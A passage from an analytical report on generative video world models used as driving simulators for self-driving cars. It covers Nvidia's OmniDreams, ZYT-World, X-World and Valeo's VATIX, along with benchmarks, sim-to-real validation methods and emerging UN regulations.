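4. It distilled the result into a student model that removes noise in two steps. The student generated video from its own earlier frames, and Nvidia adjusted it until whole clips statistically resembled the teacher's. This practice on imperfect input limits the build-up of errors.

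Nvidia measured realism with the Fréchet video distance (FVD). A separate neural network describes each video as a list of numbers, and FVD compares those numbers for real and generated videos:

FVD = ‖*μ*ᵣ − *μ*₉‖² + Tr(*Σ*ᵣ + *Σ*₉ − 2(*Σ*ᵣ*Σ*₉)^½),

where *μ* is the average, *Σ* is the covariance (how the numbers vary together), Tr adds up a matrix's diagonal entries, and the subscripts r and 9 stand for real and generated videos. Lower is better. A low score means that the generated videos resemble real ones as a group, though any one of them may still contain a serious mistake. Scores from tests with different clips aren't comparable.

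Nvidia also ran detection software on the generated video and checked whether it found the vehicles and lane lines that should be there. The vehicle and lane-line scores each range from 0 to 1 and fall when the software misses something or reports something that isn't there. The vehicle score allows for some error in distance.

| Version of OmniDreams (one camera) | FVD | Vehicle detection | Lane detection |
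|---|---|---|---|
| Generates a whole clip at once | 26.8 | 0.378 | 0.823 |
| Uses only earlier frames | 31.7 | 0.221 | 0.775 |
| Distilled to two steps | 24.8 | 0.400 | 0.828 |

A fast student model rarely does better than the slow model it learned from. Nvidia attributes the student's better results partly to the 58,000 high-quality clips it selected for distillation, so the table doesn't show that cutting the number of steps is harmless.

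Errors still accumulate during a run. Nvidia divided 20-second runs into four equal parts and compared each part with the same set of real videos. FVD, which measures distance from real video, nearly tripled from 95.5 in the first five seconds to 268.4 in the last five. In an earlier version, whose teacher model had trained on shorter clips, it rose from 109.3 to 409.2. Despite this increase, Nvidia says the model keeps "decent quality" for minutes.

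### How it reaches real-time speed

Real time for OmniDreams means 30 frames a second. With one camera, a single GB300 (an Nvidia data-centre chip) generates eight frames in 118 milliseconds, or 68 frames a second. With four cameras, one chip generates 12 frames a second, four chips generate 48, and 16 chips generate 105.

Most of the speed comes from the two-step student, the short memory and a small, fast decoder. With that decoder, FVD worsens from 24.8 to 45.4 and the vehicle detection score falls from 0.400 to 0.376. The system that runs at the speeds above therefore produces less realistic pictures than the best results in the table.

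Running simulations in real time can also waste money. A million simulated miles at 25 mph would take about 97,000 chip-hours if each four-camera simulation ran on one chip, slower than real time. With 16 chips per simulation, it would take about 181,000 chip-hours because the chips would spend more of their time exchanging data.

### Connecting it to driving software

Nvidia connected OmniDreams to AlpaSim, its open-source driving simulator, and to Alpamayo, its open driving model. Alpamayo receives the camera images and plans a path. AlpaSim moves the car and the traffic, then sends their new positions to OmniDreams, which generates the next images.

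The four-camera version generates 16 frames, or 533 milliseconds of video, at a time. AlpaSim has to set everyone's movements for that period before OmniDreams can draw it. This causes a delay like GAIA-2's but longer. At 65 mph, a car can travel 15.5 metres before it reacts to a newly visible traffic cone, so the simulation would make the driving software seem slower to react than it is.

Nvidia then tested whether OmniDreams gives the same results as NuRec, its simulator based on Gaussian splatting. It ran four driving policies (programs that decide how the car moves) through 501 recorded scenes in each simulator, for 20 seconds per scene, and counted collisions and departures from the road. The policies ranked in the same order in both simulators. Nvidia calls this direct evidence that OmniDreams is "a faithful proxy of the real world".

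That conclusion goes too far. Three of the four policies were the same version of Alpamayo with four, two and one cameras, and almost any usable simulator should show that a driver with fewer cameras does worse. NuRec is also a simulator, though it is reliable near the recorded path. Nvidia counted incidents only while the car was within 4 metres of that path, so the test provides little evidence about the larger departures for which engineers need a generator.

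In another experiment, Nvidia took the paths that cars had driven in both simulators, replayed each path in OmniDreams and in NuRec, and grouped the videos by average distance from the recorded drive. The two were about equally realistic close to the recording. Farther away, NuRec's FVD rose sharply, while OmniDreams' FVD stayed much steadier. This supports Waymo's criticism of reconstruction, although FVD would barely change if a simulator invented a driveway.

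### A driving policy made from the simulator

Nvidia also turned OmniDreams into a driving policy, reasoning that a model that can predict how a street will look a second later must have learned something about how traffic moves. The policy takes images from a wide front camera and a telephoto camera, along with the car's last 1.6 seconds of motion, and predicts the car's path for the next 6.4 seconds. Nvidia trained it to predict video and paths together, but on the road it would compute only the path.

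Nvidia compared it with Alpamayo 1.5 in 574 reconstructed scenes. The measure was the share of 20-second runs that included a collision:

| Type of collision | Alpamayo 1.5 (about 10 billion parameters) | OmniDreams policy (about 2 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 6.9% | 4.2% |
| Front | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| Side | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Rear | 5.3% | 3.0% |

If each scene ran once, the totals correspond to about 40 and 24 collisions. Nearly all of the difference is in rear collisions, which depend on what the simulated driver behind does. If that driver follows a recorded path and can't brake, a policy can avoid being hit by keeping close to the speed of the original car. The difference is less than one scene in front collisions, which are better evidence of the policy's own driving. Nvidia calls the results preliminary, but they show that a much smaller model made from a video generator can perform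 at least as well as Alpamayo.

### ZYT-World and X-World

*ZYT-World* (Hu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator for a car with seven cameras, including four fisheye cameras that see more than 180 degrees. The simulator keeps each camera's own resolution and projection because driving software that learned from distorted fisheye images may misread less distorted ones. Many other simulators use the same resolution and projection for every camera.

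The original model removes noise in 40 steps and the final one in a single step. The team combined consistency and adversarial distillation with the method Nvidia used. In the adversarial stage, a second network evaluates all seven views together, so it can detect when a car looks right in each view but moves differently between views.

Hu and colleagues emphasise that the one-step model stays within 11% of its teacher on several measures of image quality. The gap is wider on a measure that matters to driving software. The team ran the same object detector on real and generated versions of 249 scenes and scored how well the detections matched, from 0 to 1. The teacher scored 0.712 and the one-step model scored 0.581, which is 18% lower. A video can evidently keep its general appearance while some objects in it become harder to recognise.

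The complete system generates four frames a second for all seven cameras on two GPUs. The team calls this real time, but its training video has ten frames a second. If both figures refer to the same kind of frame, one second of driving takes two and a half seconds to generate.

ZYT-World can also reuse images of a street from an earlier drive. It retrieves up to four stored images taken within 20 metres of the car's position and with a similar heading, and uses them to generate the new views. To train this ability, the team rebuilt recorded scenes with Gaussian splatting, rendered them along a different path and had the model reproduce the original video from those renderings. They made nearly a million pairs of renderings and original videos. A similar method could help Waymo keep a rerouted drive consistent with the real street.

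The evidence that the memory works is still limited. The version with memory scored 0.726 on object detection, against 0.712 without it, but the two versions were trained separately, so the difference may have other causes. The team shows examples of revisited streets but didn't test revisits separately. It also didn't run a driving policy in ZYT-World, so the only evidence that the video is useful downstream comes from running detectors on it.

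One of its tests is relevant to the closure signs that Waymo's cars drove past. It showed that compressing and decoding real video loses much of the text, even when the model generates nothing. The team used text-reading software to compare the writing before and after. On a scale where 1 means identical, the similarity was 0.47 with a large decoder and 0.33 with the small one that makes ZYT-World fast.

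XPeng has connected its simulator to its own driving software. In one example from *X-World*, the real car had waited behind a vehicle that turned out to be parked, and in the simulation the new software drove around it. In another, engineers added a cyclist who darted out from behind a black car, and the software stopped. X-World's list of road users is easier to edit than OmniDreams' drawing, but the model has to infer where each object belongs in seven camera images. XPeng published no measurements of how well it does this.

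### Do most driving simulators start from scratch?

Most of the recent published systems start from an existing model. OmniDreams and HelloWorld start from Cosmos, X-World starts from an open general video model called Wan 2.2, and ZYT-World's design allows it to start from Wan's weights too. This differs from Waymo's description of the industry. Waymo contrasted its own model with most others, which it said companies train from scratch on only the road data they collect.

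Some of these simulators appeared after Waymo's announcement, but adapting general video models to driving was already common. *MAD* (Rahimi, Gerard and colleagues, 2026), from the month before the announcement, treats this as an established but resource-intensive method and proposes a more efficient one. *How Far Can 5,500 Hours of Driving Take You?* (Besnier, Cao and colleagues, 2026) states that most of the recent driving models of this kind adapt general ones. Waymo may still be right about the models that companies use internally, since Wayve and Tesla both appear to rely on driving footage, but people outside those companies cannot count those models.

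### Does general pre-training help?

*DriveWAM* (Shi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test. The team built a driving policy from Wan 2.2, training one version from Wan's existing weights and another from random weights, with the same 100,000 driving clips and the same number of training steps. Both versions predicted a car's path over the next four seconds. The average displacement error is the mean distance between the predicted and real positions over those four seconds, and the final displacement error is the distance at the end.

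| Starting weights | Driving clips | Average error | Final error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 100,000 | 1.10 m | 3.26 m |
| General video model | 100,000 | 0.83 m | 2.47 m |
| General video model | 4,000 | 1.01 m | 2.95 m |

General pre-training reduced both errors by about a quarter. With pre-training, 4,000 clips (22 hours of driving) gave better results than 100,000 clips (about 556 hours) without it.

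The benefit disappeared when Shi and colleagues trained the model to predict only paths, not video. Its average error was 1.23 metres, worse than that of a model trained from random weights. A model can apparently lose what it learned from general video if its later training doesn't use that knowledge. Waymo would have to avoid the same problem in post-training, for example when it teaches the model to produce lidar.

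This experiment is a limited test of Waymo's claim. It measures a driving policy rather than a simulator. The starting weights came through a robot-control project, so they may reflect training on more than general video. A model that started from random weights might also catch up with longer training.

Besnier and colleagues provide contrary evidence. At the research laboratory of the car-parts maker Valeo, they trained a 9-billion-parameter model from scratch on 5,500 hours of driving. On nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings, they compared it with Vista and GEM, two earlier models that adapt general video generators. Their model's FVD was 25.5, against 89.4 for Vista and 158.5 for GEM. Its FID, the equivalent measure for single images, was 2.7, against 6.9 and 10.5.

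Driving data alone can therefore produce very realistic driving video. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pre-training. The new model had about three times as much driving data as its rivals, and the team retrained all of its parameters for the test, whereas only some of Vista's and GEM's were adjusted. The model also depends indirectly on general video, because it uses Wan's compressor to encode and decode its pictures. The test clips were 2.5 seconds long and showed ordinary driving.

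Another of the team's experiments shows why such scores can't establish how well a simulator handles rare events. The team trained a smaller model once on all 5,500 hours of footage and once on only 55 hours, repeating the clips so that the total amount of training stayed the same. The average prediction error rose by just 4%, from 0.0939 to 0.0980, even though removing 99% of the footage must have removed nearly all the unusual events in it. A simulator could likewise lose the ability to generate rare events, such as an encounter with an elephant, with little effect on its FVD.

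Rahimi and colleagues write that general video models fall short as driving simulators because they lack structured motion and physically consistent interactions. *DriveLaW* (2025) reports that training a video generator on driving video improved a driving policy that uses the generator's internal representations. The policy's score rose by 3.2 points on NAVSIM, a planning benchmark. The score goes up to 100 and combines collisions, staying on the road, safety margins, comfort and progress. Human drivers get 94.8, so 3.2 points is a substantial gain.

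None of these experiments tests a case like the elephant, which appears in general video but not in the driving data. Nvidia's work on uncommon objects comes closest. When engineers edited an unusual animal into the first image, OmniDreams at first produced distorted video because the drawing had no box for the animal. Nvidia trained another version with some of the boxes missing, so that it learned to keep an object moving plausibly without a box. The examples look convincing, but the edited image already shows what the animal looks like, so the model only has to generate its motion. Nvidia also didn't compare this version with one without general pre-training.

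General pre-training clearly reduces the amount of driving data needed. Waymo's larger claim, about situations its cars have never encountered, is plausible but has not been tested in public. That claim matters more to Waymo than the data savings because the company already has so many recordings.

### The systems compared

VATIX is the name of Valeo's model. "Undisclosed" means that the developer has not published the information.

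| | Waymo World Model | OmniDreams | ZYT-World | X-World | VATIX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Genie 3 | Cosmos-Predict 2.5 | Own design; can start from Wan | Wan 2.2 | None, apart from Wan's compressor |
| Driving data | Undisclosed | About 21,500 hours | Millions of 8-second clips | 10-second clips; number undisclosed | 5,500 hours |
| Cameras | Number undisclosed | One or four | Seven | Seven | One |
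| Lidar | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Speed | One variant described as real-time; figures undisclosed | 68 frames a second (one camera, one GPU); 105 (four cameras, 16 GPUs) | 4 frames a second (seven cameras, two GPUs) | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Open weights | None announced | Yes | None announced | None announced | Yes |
| Published evaluation | Clips only | Video quality, object detection and closed-loop driving | Video quality, object detection and agreement between cameras | Examples only | Video quality and how closely the video follows a set path |

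## Experiments that compare simulated driving with real driving

For a result from a generated scene to count as safety evidence, it has to help engineers estimate how often cars will fail on the road. If they divide everything a car can encounter into separate situations, the overall failure rate is

*R* = Σᵢ *f*ᵢ *p*ᵢ,

where *f*ᵢ is how often situation *i* occurs per mile and *p*ᵢ is the probability that the driving software fails in it. A situation that occurs once per 10 million miles and has a 20% failure rate adds 2 failures per 100 million miles. If the simulated version is easier than the real one, perhaps because the edge of a flood stands out more clearly, the software might fail only 5% of the time in the simulator. Engineers would then calculate 0.5 failures per 100 million miles. More runs wouldn't correct this. After 10,000 runs, the margin of error around the 5% would be less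 than half a percentage point, and the figure would still be wrong by a factor of four.

A generator doesn't supply the frequencies, and an error in them matters just as much. If the situation in the example really occurs once per 5 million miles, the true figure is 4 failures per 100 million miles, eight times the estimate. The calculated total also leaves out failures on the road in situations that nobody thinks to simulate.

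*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes one way to look for such gaps. Waymo chose more than 13,000 test scenarios for San Francisco and Phoenix, mainly by analysing its driving data and systematically working out which conflicts could arise. It then reviewed cases in which a test driver had taken over and a simulation showed that the car would otherwise have crashed. If the set contained nothing similar to one of these cases, it was incomplete. This method only finds gaps that test drivers have already run into.

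*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies of the sim-to-real gap. It distinguishes false confidence, when a simulator is too easy and doesn't expose real failures, from false alarms, when it shows failures that wouldn't happen on the road. These errors can cancel out in an average. Suppose the software fails in 20 out of 100 scenes on the road. If it fails in 20 other scenes in the simulator, the simulated failure rate is exactly right, but engineers who rely on the simulator will miss every real failure.

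### Looking right, perceiving and driving

There are three different things to test in a simulator:

- whether the pictures look right
- whether the driving software perceives the scene as it would perceive the real one
- whether the software then drives the same way

A simulator can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, a generated traffic cone may look perfect to a person and still cause the software to make a mistake. The software may also drive correctly when the picture is crude but every vehicle is in the right place.

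Video-quality scores such as FVD measure only how videos look. FVD compares groups of videos, so a pedestrian missing from one video hardly changes the score, and calculating it doesn't involve any driving software.

Only 61 of the studies in the review, about a quarter, reported measurements from more than one of four categories: sensor data and perception, the software's behaviour, the vehicle's motion, and safety outcomes. Lambertenghi and colleagues write that even these studies don't necessarily show which simulator errors change a test's result.

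### DrivingGen: when good video hides bad driving

In *DrivingGen*, Zhou, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested 14 video models on 400 scenes, including some with fog, snow, floods or sandstorms. Each model received a front-camera image and a description of what should happen next, and generated 100 frames. Half of the scenes also came with a path for the car to follow, which the researchers could give to models that accept one. They used software to work out the car's path from each generated video, and measured its average distance from the intended path. They also used an AI model to judge whether road users who disappeared had a reason to, such as passing behind a truck.

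These are some of the results for the scenes with a set path. The distances are presumably in metres.

| Model | Type | FVD (lower is better) | Average distance from the path | Videos with no unexplained disappearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.2 | General video | 194 | 27.4 | 90% |
| Cosmos-Predict2 | Robots and vehicles | 261 | 22.4 | 90% |
| Kling 2.1 | General video, commercial | 321 | 30.0 | 97% |
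| Vista | Driving | 393 | 19.7 | 87% |
| VaViM | Driving | 1,222 | 41.9 | 97% |

A developer who chose a simulator by only one measure could easily choose badly. Wan had the best FVD of all 14 models, but in about one in ten of its videos a road user vanished for no reason. If a cyclist in front of the car vanished, driving software that had failed to brake would appear to have driven safely. VaViM had by far the worst FVD, but road users seldom vanished from its videos. Its motion was the least steady of any model.

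Vista followed the path most closely, but its average error of almost 20 metres would make it useless for testing whether a car can stop in time. Some of that error may come from the software that worked out the path, since paths are harder to work out from blurred or unstable video.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that general models produce better-looking video than driving models but break the physics of vehicle motion, which driving models reproduce more realistically. Waymo combines general pre-training with driving post-training to try to get both good visuals and realistic motion. DrivingGen doesn't show whether this works, because neither Genie 3 nor the World Model was among the 14 models tested. The benchmark also uses only one camera, and the researchers didn't connect any driving software to the videos.

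*WorldLens* (Liang, Kong and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, also tests whether generated scenes follow driving commands and are useful for other driving tasks. In its tests, the scenes often looked convincing but failed "physically or behaviorally".

### Waymo's test with real and generated video

Four months before Waymo announced the World Model, a team mostly from Waymo and Google DeepMind published *Drive&Gen* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), an experiment that tested more than the appearance of generated video. The team gave the same planning software real videos and generated versions of the same scenes. The generator received the positions of the road users, the road map, the car's motion, the weather and the angle of the sun, so it could imitate each recording closely.

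The planner can produce different paths from the same video, so the researchers tested whether the generated video changed the paths by more than this ordinary variation. For each scene, they took ten paths planned from the real video and ten from the generated one, and measured how far apart the two groups were. They then split all 20 paths at random into two new groups of ten and measured again, repeating this 1,000 times. If fewer than 5% of the random splits produced groups that were farther apart than the original two, they concluded that the planner had responded differently to the generated video.

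The experiment used 5,000 scenes. If the generated videos had affected the planner exactly as the real ones did, about 95% of scenes would have shown no detectable difference.

| Video given to the planner | FVD | Average path error over 5 seconds | Scenes with no detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | – | 0.75 m | – |
| Generated, same conditions | 39.9 | 0.86 m | 69.6% |
| Generated without the positions of road users | 39.0 | 1.12 m | 55.3% |
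| Generated, changed to rain | 151.3 | 0.87 m | 69.3% |
| Generated, changed to night | 493.4 | 0.88 m | 67.7% |

FVD was misleading for a driving test in two cases. When the researchers withheld the positions of the road users, the generator put vehicles in the wrong places and the planner's error rose by about 30%, but FVD improved slightly. When they changed the scenes to night, the planner's response barely changed, but FVD became 12 times worse because it was mostly measuring how unusual night driving is in the dataset.

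The planner's response differed detectably in about 30% of scenes, whereas chance alone would account for 5%. Some of the other 69.6% aren't good matches either. Even when vehicles were in the wrong places, more than half of the scenes showed no detectable difference, probably because many scenes have no vehicle that affects the car's path and because ten paths per group can reveal only fairly large differences.

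The comparison also assumes that the right path doesn't depend on the weather. A careful planner should drive more slowly in rain than in sunshine, but this test would count that as a difference.

The World Model probably produces much better video than this generator, whose clips had 17 frames of 128 by 128 pixels. If the camera had a 60-degree field of view, a pedestrian 100 metres away would be about 2 pixels high. The planner only proposed paths and never drove, so its mistakes couldn't accumulate. Even so, Waymo has a published method for measuring how its software responds to generated video. It could apply this method to the World Model, but it has not published such a result.

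Planning software has responded more consistently to reconstructed scenes. In *RealEngine*, planners' scores on the NAVSIM benchmark differed by only about 1% between real sensor data and a reconstruction. This test also had no closed loop, and it compared overall scores, so opposite errors in different scenes could have cancelled out.

### Driving the same route in both worlds

The most direct test is to record a real drive, recreate its starting conditions in a simulator, let the same version of the software drive, and compare the two paths. Waabi, a Canadian company that develops self-driving trucks, has promoted this as a standard for the industry. According to Transport Topics' *Waabi Says Virtual Robotrucks Give Real-World Results*, the company records all of a truck's sensor data and the state of its driving model, then starts the simulation from a chosen moment in the recording.

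*Simulator realism* (Urtasun, 2025), by Waabi's founder, explains why a simulator needs to do more than match the overall statistics of real driving. A truck might brake hard in simulation because it wrongly detects pedestrians in crowds, and brake hard just as often on the road because it wrongly detects scraps of tyre. Engineers who studied the simulated braking would then try to fix the pedestrian errors, which don't cause the braking on the road.

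Waabi runs each simulation in a closed loop, typically for tens of seconds, and calculates

realism score = (1 − average relative distance) × 100,

where the distance is between the truck's real and simulated paths. Its simulator scored 99.7%, which Urtasun calls "irrefutable evidence" that it faithfully replicates real driving.

The method is good, but the score is less informative than it sounds. Urtasun doesn't say what the distance is relative to. If it is the distance travelled, a truck that covers 580 metres in 20 seconds at 65 mph could be 1.7 metres from its real position and still score 99.7%. An error of that size would seldom matter along the road, but sideways it would put part of the truck in the next lane. An average can also hide a rare large error. It would still be 99.7% if 99 drives matched perfectly and the hundredth was off by 30%.

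Urtasun also doesn't give the number of tests. The five published examples are ordinary highway manoeuvres, such as taking an exit or making room for merging traffic. None shows the simulator reproducing a real failure, and a simulator that is accurate in ordinary driving may be less so in the few seconds before a crash.

#### Finding the source of the difference

If the real and simulated paths differ, the cause could be the sensor data, the traffic or the simulated vehicle's response to the controls. *Industrial-Grade Sensor Simulation via Gaussian Splatting* (2025) isolates the effect of the sensor data. The researchers took 50 recordings in which a car followed another vehicle or another vehicle cut in. They simulated each one twice, once giving the driving software what the real car had perceived and once making it perceive the scene from reconstructed sensor data. The two simulated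 paths drifted from the real one by similar amounts, so the reconstructed sensor data added little error.

The vehicle's motion can be a much larger problem. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) describes how researchers used a simulator to find conditions under which a real car could safely attempt stunts such as a J-turn, where a reversing car spins round to face its direction of travel. They then compared the real measurements with simulations of the same conditions. The paper reports that the simulated car had 3.5 to 11 times the real car's peak sideways acceleration but only about a tenth of its peak roll, although neither set of data looked wrong by itself.

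Like a stunt, a swerve to avoid a wrong-way driver is an extreme manoeuvre. A generated video of that swerve could look excellent even if the car turned more sharply than its tyres would allow.

### Using a few real drives to correct many simulated ones

A simulator doesn't have to be perfectly accurate if engineers can measure and correct its errors. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, a team from Nvidia, Harvard and Stanford, adapted a statistical technique called control variates for this purpose. They paired real drives with simulations of the same scenes under the same driving policy, then added simulations that had no real counterpart. The estimate of real performance is

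*F*ₚ − *β*(*G*ₚ − *G*ₑ),

where *F*ₚ is the average of the real measurements, *G*ₚ the average in the paired simulations, *G*ₑ the average in the extra simulations, and *β* a factor that depends on how closely real and simulated results vary together.

For example, suppose the measurement is the closest distance to another vehicle, and the average in the paired simulations is one metre greater than in the extra ones. The paired scenes were probably less crowded than usual, so the method subtracts *β* metres from the real average. If the simulator adds half a metre to every distance, the error cancels out because it affects both simulated averages equally.

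Luo and colleagues tested this with Nvidia's reconstruction-based simulator. At intersections, they had 138 paired drives and 781 extra simulations. The correlation between real and simulated distances was 0.995, and the simulations reduced the variance of the estimate by 82.9%. Without them, the team would have needed 807 real drives for an equally precise estimate.

The benefit depends on the correlation. The method reduces the variance by a fraction of about *ρ*² · *k*/(*k* + *n*), where *ρ* is the correlation, *k* the number of extra simulations and *n* the number of pairs. At a correlation of 0.5, the same intersection data would reduce the variance by only about 21%. The team also tested a four-legged robot for which the correlation was 0.07, and the simulations improved the estimate by less than half a percent. A poor simulator adds little to the estimate instead of distorting it.

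Rare failures are harder to compare. If none of the 138 real drives contains a collision, every real result is the same, and engineers can't calculate how well simulated collisions correlate with real ones. At a rate of 2 failures per 100 million miles, collecting ten real failures would take about 500 million miles of driving. Luo and colleagues say that their method estimates averages and that developers have to study the worst cases separately.

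A test track can help because engineers can stage a situation there instead of waiting for it to occur. If the software fails in 20% of encounters with a certain cone layout, 50 staged runs should produce about ten failures, which engineers could compare with simulations of the same runs. They could stage cones, dummy pedestrians and shallow floods, but not a raging fire.

### The reconstructed crashes in Chandler

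Waymo used simulation as safety evidence long before it had a world model. For a 2021 study, it collected information on every fatal crash in Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017, and left out those in conditions where its cars didn't operate (Waymo, *Replaying real life*, 2021). It reconstructed the remaining crashes and simulated what would have happened if the Waymo Driver had replaced one of the people involved. *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021) presents the full study.

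Claims Journal's *Alphabet’s Waymo Says Its Tech Would Avoid Fatal Human Crashes* (2021) reports 72 crashes, 20 of which involved a pedestrian or cyclist. In 52 simulations, the Waymo Driver replaced the driver who had started the crash, and it avoided all 52 crashes. When it replaced the driver responding to someone else's mistake, it avoided 82%, 9to5Google reported. The only crashes it neither avoided nor made less severe were those in which another vehicle hit the simulated car from behind.

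The responder simulations are a harder test of driving skill than the simulations behind the first result. Many fatal crashes begin when someone speeds, runs a red light or drives drunk, and software that obeys traffic law will avoid those almost by definition, so the first result is less impressive than it sounds.

Waymo started with every fatal crash in one city over ten years, so the study's mix of situations came from real life. This is an important advantage over a collection of generated scenes. The frequencies in the formula came from police records, and the failure probabilities came from the simulations.

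But human crashes can't reveal the new kinds of crash that driving software might cause. A study of drunk and speeding drivers in Chandler would not have shown that Waymo cars would enter closed freeway lanes or drive into floodwater they had detected. The study didn't test the simulator either, because no Waymo car had been in those crashes and there was no real outcome to compare with the simulated one. Claims Journal noted that the study wasn't an independent assessment.

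Waymo had the same difficulty with another early method. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes simulations of what a car would have done if its test driver had not taken over. Waymo ran the same software version from the moment of the takeover and checked whether the simulated car would have hit anyone. Where necessary, it also simulated how other road users would have reacted. Because the driver did take over, nobody can know whether the simulated outcome is right. Waymo could check the method on ordinary drives by simulating the ten seconds after a random point, as if a takeover had happened there, and comparing the result with what the car really did.

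### Does training on generated scenes improve real driving?

Wang and colleagues also tested whether generated video is useful for training. They gave their planner 40,000 more training steps on real video and, in a separate version, 20,000 steps on a million generated videos followed by 20,000 on real ones. They then measured the error of both versions on real recordings, including recordings of rain and of night driving:

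| Real test recordings | Before the extra training | After real video only | After generated, then real video |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.755 m | 0.747 m | 0.733 m |
| Rain | 0.854 m | 0.848 m | 0.838 m |
| Night | 0.737 m | 0.733 m | 0.710 m |

The generated video helped in all three cases. It helped most at night, where it reduced the error by 3% compared with training on real video alone, which is only about 2 centimetres averaged over a five-second path. The researchers give no margin of error, so it isn't clear how much the results would vary if they repeated the training. At night, the planner's error over the first second was slightly higher than before any extra training.

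Rain and darkness are less common than dry daylight, but they are not rare. The generated videos also copied the conditions of real drives, so the researchers could use the path a real car had taken as the correct answer. An invented elephant scene has no recorded path to learn from, so Waymo would have to define good driving another way, such as through reinforcement learning. The simulator would then also have to predict correctly what happens after each action.

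A better test of the World Model would be to train one version of the Driver with generated floods and one without, then run both on the recordings from Waymo cars that have encountered deep water. The result would be imprecise because there are only a few such recordings, but it would measure the benefit that Waymo built the model to provide.

### Learning a simulator's mistakes

The main objection to training in a generated world is that the driving software may learn the generator's mistakes. Reinforcement learning makes this more likely because it favours whatever scores well in the simulator, even if the score depends on an error. If generated pedestrians sometimes vanish when a car gets close, software that keeps going will avoid some collisions that would happen on a real road, and it may learn to brake too late. Testing with the same generator would miss the problem, because the pedestrians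 would vanish in the test too.

Developers can test the driving software on real recordings that they kept out of its training. This should show whether the software brakes late around pedestrians, because there are plenty of recordings of pedestrians. The test works less well for the rarest events, where the simulator is most valuable. For example, there may be no real scan of an elephant to check against.

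Another safeguard is to mix real and generated data, or to finish training on real data as Wang and colleagues did. Real examples can correct errors that affect ordinary driving, such as lane markings that are too clean, but they can't directly correct what the software has learned about tornadoes if every tornado in its training was synthetic. Too much real data at the end might make the software forget the rare scenes.

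The most convincing reply is that engineers can use generated scenes to find failures without using them to prove safety. Suppose they simulate 1,000 scenes, and the software would really fail in 50 of them. The simulator reproduces 80% of those failures and also shows false failures in 5% of the other 950 scenes. Engineers would then have about 88 failures to investigate, of which 40 are real. This is useful because they would find most of the problems while checking less than a tenth of the scenes. But the software would also really fail in ten of the roughly 912 scenes where the simulator showed no failure, or about 1.1%. Those results would give a company almost no useful evidence that its cars fail in fewer than one case in 10,000.

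Engineers can also confirm a suspected failure by replaying related recordings or staging the situation on a test track. To confirm a pass, they would need to know that the simulator hadn't left out anything that would have caused a failure, which is why it matters so much whether a simulator reproduces failures that have already happened. Urtasun similarly distinguishes between using a simulator to catch software bugs, to find where a system fails, and to support a formal safety case. Each use requires more realism than the one before. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* provides evidence mainly for comparing versions of driving software, because its ranking test used another simulator as the reference.

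### What regulators and standards ask for

UN Regulation No. 157, which has covered automated lane-keeping systems since 2021, allows manufacturers to use simulation as evidence, particularly for situations that are difficult to stage on a track or a road. They must show that the simulator is valid for the situation and that its results correlate with physical tests. Paired drives could meet that requirement, unlike a good FVD score or a convincing clip.

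On 24 June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous vehicles, which take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). Manufacturers must carry out credible testing, have their safety processes audited, and provide structured evidence that their system poses no unreasonable risk, according to Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026). They must also monitor their vehicles in service, which lets regulators check predictions from simulation against real driving. For example, if a company predicted 0.5 failures per 100 million miles and its fleet has 2 over that distance, something in its simulations or the frequencies it used was wrong.

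Xinhua lists the United States among the markets that endorsed the rules, but the rules won't bind Waymo there unless American regulators adopt them. US manufacturers certify their own vehicles and don't need federal approval before using driving software. Under UL 4600, a voluntary standard for autonomous products, developers should provide a safety case (a structured argument with evidence for each claim) and justify any reliance on simulation. California can withhold permits, as it has done for Waymo's freeway driving, but it hasn't said publicly how accurate a simulator must be.

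*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) states that neither simulation alone nor real driving alone provides enough information to decide that a system is ready. That leaves open how much engineers should rely on a generated scene when no real drive resembles it. They could partly check such a scene with a physical test that shares its most important features. For the elephant, they could put a life-size foam model on a test track, drive towards it at several speeds, and check whether the Driver detects it and brakes at the same distances as in the World Model. This would test whether the car stops for an elephant, though not how a live one moves.
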